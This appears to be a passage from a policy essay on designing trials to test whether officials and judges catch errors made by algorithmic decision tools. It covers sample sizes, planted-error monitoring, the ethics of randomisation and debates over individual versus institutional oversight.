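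The primary outcomes are the error-correction rate, the false-override rate and the share of final decisions that are wrong. Before anyone opens a file, the office commits itself to adopting the new procedure only if it meets three conditions:

1. Officials correct significantly more of the tool's errors than under the current procedure.
2. Even at the top of its margin of error, their false-override rate is low enough that overrides remove more errors than they add. If they correct 70% of errors, the limit is 7.8%.
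3. They make fewer wrong decisions than the group without AI.

An office could add a separate limit for wrong refusals.

#### How many files it takes

Suppose officials now correct 50% of the tool's errors, and the office wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong outputs that each group must review:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

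The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that if the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a significant difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the *power* of the test at 80%, meaning that four out of five such trials would detect a real rise from 50% to 70%. The middle bracket measures how much results vary from case to case, as officials correct some errors and miss others. The last bracket is the size of the rise. Because the formula divides by its square, smaller rises take many more wrong outputs to detect. A rise from 50% to only 60% would take 385 per group.

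If 10% of the outputs are wrong, each group has to review about 910 files to meet 91 errors.

This calculation assumes that every result is independent, but a careful official will catch most of her 20 errors and a careless one only a few. The *intra-official correlation* measures how similar one official's results are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than results from different officials, and 1 if each official catches either everything or nothing. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that, if officials correct 50% of errors on average, about a third of them have a true rate below 39% or above 61%.

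To allow for this, the office multiplies the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, where 20 is the number of wrong outputs per official. Each group then needs about 178 wrong outputs, or 1,780 files. Nine officials with 200 files each would just cover that, but the formula slightly underestimates the sample needed for such small groups, so the protocol uses ten officials per group.

| Assumptions | Wrong outputs per group | Files per group | Officials per group |
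|---|---|---|---|
| All results independent, 10% of outputs wrong | 91 | 910 | – |
| Correlation 0.05, 10% wrong | 178 | 1,780 | 9 |
| Correlation 0.15, 10% wrong | 351 | 3,510 | 18 |
| Correlation 0.05, 2% wrong | 105 | 5,250 | 27 |

The last row shows the problem with rare errors. An office with a very accurate tool could save work by raising the share of wrong outputs in the test to 10%, but this might make officials more alert than usual. To see how much the higher share affects them, the office could give some officials sets with 5% wrong outputs and others sets with 10%.

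Each group also reviews 1,800 correct outputs. Because each official reviews 180 of them, with the same correlation of 0.05, they provide only about as much information as 181 independent outputs. If officials wrongly overrode 4% of the correct outputs, the upper end of the margin of error would be about 7%, and the procedure would meet the second condition. At 5%, the upper end would be above 8%, and the procedure would fail.

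For the same reason, the comparison with the group without AI would reliably detect only a large gap, such as 15% wrong decisions without AI and 6% with it. An office that cares most about this comparison should have every official work both with and without the tool, so that differences between people largely cancel out. Magesh and colleagues did this in Colorado because adjudicators differed so much that comparing separate groups wasn't feasible. The same approach is riskier for comparing two procedures, since an official who has learned to form her own view first may keep doing so under the other procedure.

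The 30 officials would do 6,000 reviews, and agreeing on the right answers beforehand would take at least 4,000 more. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's time. An office could use fewer files and give each to several officials in the same group, but the result would then depend more on which errors those files happened to contain.

### Stage two: live claims

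If the new procedure passes the test on closed files, the office tries it on new claims, because closed files cannot show how officials behave when a family is waiting for rent money. Whether the official sees the tool's recommendation is randomized by computer, and an official makes the decision either way. The software stores the recommendation in both groups. Claimants are not told which group they are in, so the recommendation can affect them only through the official's decision.

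Reviewers then decide a random sample of approvals and refusals again, without knowing which group each claim came from. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 reviewed claims per group. The office corrects any mistakes the reviewers find.

Showing advice in only some cases can distort the result. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people try to decide consistently, so an official who sees a recommendation for half of her claims might ignore it. In one of their models, a judge follows the advice only if it comes with more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed advice in half of all cases would find no effect, even though the judge would follow the tool in every case once the court adopted it fully.

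These models rest on assumptions from psychology, not measurements of real judges, but an office can check whether the problem exists. Raji and Liu describe a two-level design that economists use when one person's treatment may affect another's result. The computer would first assign each official to see advice on a quarter, half or three-quarters of her claims, and then choose those claims at random. If officials who see more advice also follow it more readily in each case, a trial that shows advice on half the claims would be a poor guide to what happens when officials see it on every claim.

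### Monitoring for fading attention

Officials may check carefully for a few months and then relax. Magesh and colleagues warn that how their adjudicators worked with AI drafts could change over a longer period and would need continuous monitoring.

The office could submit claims from invented people through its normal channels, as Houston's forensic laboratory did with invented suspects, and block any payments. If 30 officials each received one planted error a month, the office would have 90 results a quarter. That is about enough to detect a fall from 70% to 50% between two quarters in the share of planted errors that officials correct. Smaller falls would take longer to confirm. The office should decide beforehand how it will respond to a fall, for example by reducing caseloads or suspending the tool.

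Planted errors could also damage trust in the tool. In another of Raji and Liu's models, people follow advice less after they have seen it fail. Supervisors should therefore explain at the end of each quarter which mistakes were planted rather than made by the tool.

Staff in stage one know that researchers are watching and may try harder, as the Colorado adjudicators perhaps did. Extra effort would inflate the error-correction rate in every group, but would distort the comparison between groups only if some groups tried harder than others. The office should give all groups equally long briefings and avoid describing one procedure as the improved one.

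In the monitoring phase, the office can announce the programme without revealing which claims are invented. Keeping the whole programme secret would be harder to defend. The Federal Judicial Center's *Experimentation in the Law* (1981), the main published guidance on experiments in US courts, calls concealment "a doubtful course" that needs special justification.

### Is it fair to leave this to chance?

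A committee of judges, lawyers and scholars wrote that guidance for the Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. They set four conditions for considering an experiment on real cases:

- The present practice needs substantial improvement or may not work.
- There is real uncertainty about whether the new one is better.
- No other practical method, such as a simulation, can settle the matter.
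- The result will inform an actual choice about whether to adopt the new practice.

The third condition is a strong reason to start with closed files. The fourth would rule out a live trial in an office whose contract requires it to use the tool whatever the result.

Randomising live cases conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*, Greiner replies that assigning people at random does no harm when nobody knows which option is better, and gives risk scores in bail hearings as an example. Critics quoted by Law360, a legal news service, object that the better option is sometimes already known. Katy Naples-Mitchell, a lawyer at Harvard's race and justice institute, argues that plenty of research shows that jailing people before trial is harmful, so researchers must not deny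 release to a control group.

Her objection is convincing against a trial that withholds bail money from people who need it to go home, but weaker against one that withholds a score of unknown value while a judge still decides each case. Greiner's reply also goes too far. The Federal Judicial Center's committee held that unequal treatment in an experiment always does some harm that needs justifying, and that compelling people to take part is a separate harm. In the benefits office, both harms are small if an official decides every claim and reviewers correct the errors they find. If the office plans to use the tool for everyone, it should also avoid testing it only on people who can't easily object, such as recent refugees.

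European law has some room for such trials. France has a legal tradition of strict equality, but its constitution has expressly allowed public experiments since 2003, according to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Dufour's 2019 interview about the court's study is titled *Expérimentations : l'atteinte à l'égalité exige la rigueur méthodologique* (a breach of equality demands methodological rigour). The American committee made the same connection when it quoted a medical researcher's maxim that a badly designed study on people is unethical by definition. Sample size is therefore also an ethical matter, because a live trial that is too small treats people unequally and probably teaches the office nothing.

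*Introducing a randomized controlled trial into family proceedings* (2023) describes the first randomised trial in the family courts of England and Wales, which judges accommodated in live child protection proceedings.

#### Consent and personal data

The American committee wanted researchers to obtain informed consent wherever possible, but accepted that a test on volunteers may not show how a programme would work once it is compulsory. Consent is also questionable when someone depends on the office for rent and may be afraid to say no. Under the GDPR, a public authority can process personal data without consent for a task that the law gives it, provided the law covers this use of the data.

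The office should still tell claimants about the trial and let them ask for a second official to review their claim. In Dane County, defendants knew they were part of the study, according to Law360. Telling people about the trial does not reveal whether the official saw the advice in their case.

Magesh and colleagues kept all claimants' records inside the agency's secure computer system, which limited them to AI models they could run there. A European office could do the same and replace names with codes. It should also keep files with seeded errors apart from live records, so that a false income figure never reaches a real claimant's account. The officials' test results are also personal data. If managers could use them in promotion decisions, staff would have good reason to refuse to take part or to check test files more carefully than usual.

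### What changes in a court

Judges may need more persuading. Christopher Griffin, who worked on the Dane County trial, told Law360 that randomisation can seem inconsistent with the careful, individual decisions judges and lawyers are used to making. Before the trial, the Harvard team spent considerable time with judges, court commissioners, prosecutors, defence lawyers and the police. Dane County's project manager said the study would have failed without their support.

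Because of judicial independence, a court's administration may be able to arrange who receives the tool's output, but it cannot tell a judge how much weight to give it. Judges should be able to ask for the output in any case where they think they need it. Researchers would then keep that case in the group the computer had assigned it to, because moving it would make the cases in the groups differ in difficulty. The parties should see the output whenever the judge does, so that they can challenge it.

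The American committee also advises officials to check that they have the authority to run an experiment. If the experiment could cause more harm than they are entitled to impose, they should seek approval from a body with a broader public mandate. The committee recommends publishing the reasons for each experiment so that other courts can use them as informal precedents.

For the closed-file stage, a court could use judgments from another region and change the names so that judges do not recognise the cases. The planted errors would have to be indisputable, such as a misquoted statute. Nobody should plant errors in live court files. Invented cases are also much harder to disguise when lawyers and witnesses must appear.

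The live stage is harder to justify where liberty is at stake, because a court cannot give back a week in jail the way a benefits office can pay arrears. The American committee held that some harms can never be justified, however much others benefit. A court could therefore start by testing AI drafts in small civil claims. If it tests a bail score, researchers can use the Dane County method to compare the two groups' errors without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released.

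Many courts also have too few judges. Raji and Liu note that only one judge took part in the Dane County study, so its 1,891 cases are little guide to how other judges would respond. Adding more cases per judge cannot solve this. If the correlation between one judge's results is 0.05, they never count for more than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent results. A comparison that needs 91 independent results per group therefore needs at least five judges in each group, and in practice several more. Smaller courts would have to run the trial together, or compare each judge's work with and without the tool.

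## Should oversight rest with the individual official or with the institution?

If a trial shows that officials miss half of a tool's errors, their office can either give them more training and time, or decide that it relied on the wrong people and hold the managers who chose the tool accountable for its mistakes. Ben Green argues for the second option in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

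### Green's objections to oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for human involvement that is "meaningful" or at least more than superficial, but none sets a standard for judging whether it is.

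Green objects mainly that people cannot do what these policies ask. An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Green accepts that better design may help, citing laboratory studies in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, but doubts that design or training can solve the problem completely.

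Green argues that promising human oversight also does harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff when the tool fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a wrong match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

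Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. Green sees a similar contradiction in the Loomis judgment. A risk score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, but the Wisconsin court accepted the use of the score in Loomis's case because it had not changed his sentence.

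The first objection goes further than the evidence if it is read as a general claim about people. Green mentions as an exception that Allegheny's call screeners made up for many wrong scores. In a trial published after Green's article, child protection teams in Colorado probably did better with their tool than the tool would have done alone. But most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit Green's description much better. These results support the narrower claim that an agency cannot assume, without checking, that its staff can oversee a tool.

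Some evidence suggests that human oversight creates a false sense of security. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites an online experiment by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human was involved. To test whether decision-makers react the same way, researchers could describe the same tool to city councillors with and without a promise of human review, and compare how many would approve it. If the promise made no difference, this part of Green's argument would be much weaker.

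### Proof before use

Green proposes a two-stage review before an agency may use an algorithm in important decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies the tool and presents evidence that the planned oversight works. In the second, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it.

The report has to start with whether the agency should use an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software becomes. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and whether open and rigorous tests show that the algorithm deserves trust:

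| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

It is hard to classify bail decisions by how much discretion they need. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so the decision seems to need little discretion, and a well-tested score could largely replace the judge. If judges may also consider how jail would affect a defendant's children, the score can at most assist them. The law has to settle what judges should consider, because tests of a score show only how well it predicts.

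If people and an algorithm will make decisions together, Green wants the agency to test the combination first, on laypeople in a laboratory and then on practitioners. The agency could adopt the tool only if the tests suggest that decisions improve and that people can oversee it. It would then have to keep monitoring, for example to check whether overrides differ by race. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous assessment and warns that without it, human oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

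Dane County's bail tool would probably have failed Green's test, since it produced no measurable improvement. Colorado's child protection tool might have passed on the quality of decisions, though nobody knows how often the teams corrected its errors. But both findings come from using the tools on real cases, which Green's rule would have barred without prior approval. A laboratory test could easily have produced a different result, so the reviewing body could sensibly approve a limited trial first and make full adoption depend on how the trial goes.

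For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology since 2018. The council decides after a published report and an open meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded, as US agencies already do for new regulations.

Public approval makes it harder to introduce a tool quietly, but it gives less protection to people who cannot vote or who get little sympathy from voters, such as asylum seekers and defendants. A council could read an honest report showing that a tool is harsh and approve it for that reason.

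### Is the task too big for a judge?

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers what happens if courts give the AI Act's oversight role to the judges who use the system, with each judge reviewing every output and deciding whether to follow it. Banks assesses the duties, skills, motives and biases judges bring to this role and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. Banks still wants judges to take part in oversight, but in a different way that would protect fundamental rights and judicial values more reliably.

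Judges' professional duties help them oversee AI in individual cases. *The use of artificial intelligence in the administration of justice* (2026) stresses that their conduct must be compatible with the Bangalore Principles, an international code of judicial ethics that requires independence and impartiality. A judge who takes these duties seriously has good reason to question a score. But she owes them to the parties in each case, whereas Article 14 also expects overseers to notice when the system malfunctions, which may become visible only over hundreds of cases.

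Legal training teaches a judge to weigh testimony and apply the law, but not to notice that scores have crept up since the last software update. Many judges in Virginia feared blame for releasing someone who reoffended, and a judge with that fear is likely to examine a low score more critically than a high one. Overrides can also reflect bias, as in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

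Even careful and unbiased judges may differ in how they use a tool. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project at the universities of Amsterdam and Tilburg, warns that litigants could then receive unequal treatment and courts could lose any consistency gained from automation.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, argues that judges should not bear sole responsibility because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. Such a body could, for example, help set the cutoff between low and high scores, recheck a sample of outputs every month and withdraw the tool after a bad update.

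Allegheny's screeners worked around a software fault, apparently without noticing it, which illustrates why someone has to look for faulty batches of scores. Courts would have much less need for a separate body to do this if a test showed that judges with proper training and enough time reported such batches as reliably as a specialist team.

#### Who controls the controllers?

An oversight body for courts could threaten judicial independence. A justice ministry that controlled a cutoff like Kentucky's could influence thousands of decisions without speaking to a judge. In *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, Barnett and Ormerod present the view that the judiciary needs to control any new technology in the judicial process, because public confidence in the legal system depends on it.

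Judicial control would keep the government out, but judges might be slow to publish figures that embarrass their colleagues, and they would still need statisticians. Pressure can also come from within the judiciary. If a court president sees each judge's override rate and has a say in promotions, following the score becomes the safer choice for a judge's career. An oversight body could avoid this by publishing error rates only for the court as a whole and giving each judge her own figures in confidence. The court would lose little useful information, since most judges decide too few cases to be ranked reliably.

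### Building distrust into the institution

Institutions can also oversee badly. In Polish job centres, for example, some managers discouraged overrides. Laux therefore designs oversight on the assumption that people at every level may fail. The idea comes from Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because elections, courts and limits on power are based on distrust of those in office.

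Laux distinguishes overseers who help to make a decision, such as a caseworker with a risk score, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An auditor who hopes for another contract from a software company, for instance, may go easy on its product. Laux proposes six principles:

- Authorities justify their use of AI and their oversight of it, ideally with evidence.
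- Auditors rotate.
- Several people decide together.
- No oversight body has unlimited powers.
- People can appeal, complain and hold overseers to account.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Measures that improve overseers' incentives can reduce their competence. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but it also replaces them just as they have learned the job. Laux expects his oversight principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. The principles come from democratic theory, and an authority would have to test whether they reduce errors.

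The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Laux argues that two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, and that a third should join them if the aim is competence. But adding a third may not reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each officer independently rejects half of the wrong matches and a tenth of the right ones. If two officers must both confirm a match, they stop 75% of the wrong matches and lose 19% of the right ones. If a majority of three decides, they stop only 50% of the wrong matches but lose just 3% of the right ones. The third officer would therefore help the police find more of the people they are looking for, but leave innocent passers-by less protected. These figures don't hold if the officers tend to make the same mistakes.

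Laux largely agrees with Green that authorities should have to show evidence, but sees this as harder for fairness than for safety. Everyone wants fewer deaths and injuries, so a safety test has an obvious measure of success. For fairness, people first have to agree on what a good outcome is, and a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about it.

### What a person adds besides accuracy

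Neither Green nor Laux wants to remove people from these decisions. An official can learn things that are missing from a tool's data, as Allegheny's screeners did by listening to the caller. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) argues similarly for keeping bank staff involved, because real situations are often too complex for a purely algorithmic model.

European law also calls for a person to decide. The AI Act's preamble, quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), allows AI to support judges but says the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human being") argues that the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already implicitly require a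 human judge. It proposes making this requirement explicit, which suggests that the point is still open to dispute.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, link oversight to fairness in two ways that do not depend on catching errors. Oversight provides a person who can answer for the result, which software cannot do, and it leaves room for empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that he has to care for his siblings, and extends his deadlines. The student's grades were accurate, but a system that only applied the standard to those grades would have treated him unfairly. They conclude that the Act does not fully achieve these aims, partly because it lacks provisions on oversight at the organisational level.

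People also care about being heard. A woman who can explain to an official why she missed a deadline may find a refusal easier to accept than the same refusal from a machine. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

But a hearing has little value if the official has already decided, as the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually had. To measure this, an office could have officials note a provisional decision before they speak to the claimant, then count how often the conversation changes it. It could also ask claimants whether they felt heard. If most did but the conversations almost never changed a decision, the office would have to consider whether its hearings were only for show. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same concern about oversight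 in general, because oversight may lead people to trust AI more than they should.

Demanding that someone answer for the decision can end as it did in Detroit. The EDPS warns that authorities should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system. Green would make staff's responsibility depend on whether they could reasonably be expected to do the job, but would not give them complete immunity. Managers can test what is reasonable by giving staff files with planted errors. Suppose a caseworker overlooks a mistake in an AI summary, and her manager gives the same file, with the same time limit, to ten colleagues. If eight of them also miss the mistake, disciplining her would be unfair and would leave the cause in place.

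### What a trial could settle

An agency needs oversight by both the individual official and the institution, because only the official hears the claimant, but spotting a pattern requires access to many cases. Both draw on the same budget, however. With money for 20 more staff, a benefits agency could spread them across its offices to give every caseworker more time per file, or put them in a central team that rechecks samples of cases and has faults in the tool repaired.

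To compare a central team with extra time for officials, the agency could assign some offices to each option at random, leave others unchanged, and have reviewers count the wrong decisions a year later. The trials in Colorado, Pakistan and Dane County did not make this comparison. The central team should do better if the tool repeats the same few errors, and extra time should do better if the tool misses different facts in each file. If extra time clearly led to fewer wrong decisions than the central team, that would count against Green's view that agencies should stop relying on individual officials.

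The result might not last. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent through practice, and that AI is taking over the work that provided it. An agency could have officials decide some cases without the tool every month, to keep them in practice and show whether their skills are fading. An individual caseworker can hardly arrange this herself.

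Even a perfect experiment would not settle other disagreements. Green argues that if overseers corrected every error a surveillance tool made, the tool would still expand surveillance, and critics would find it harder to oppose. Whether a city should accept that is a political question. Researchers can estimate how many more harmless people judges jail than an algorithm would, but whether a right to a human judge justifies those extra detentions is also a political question.
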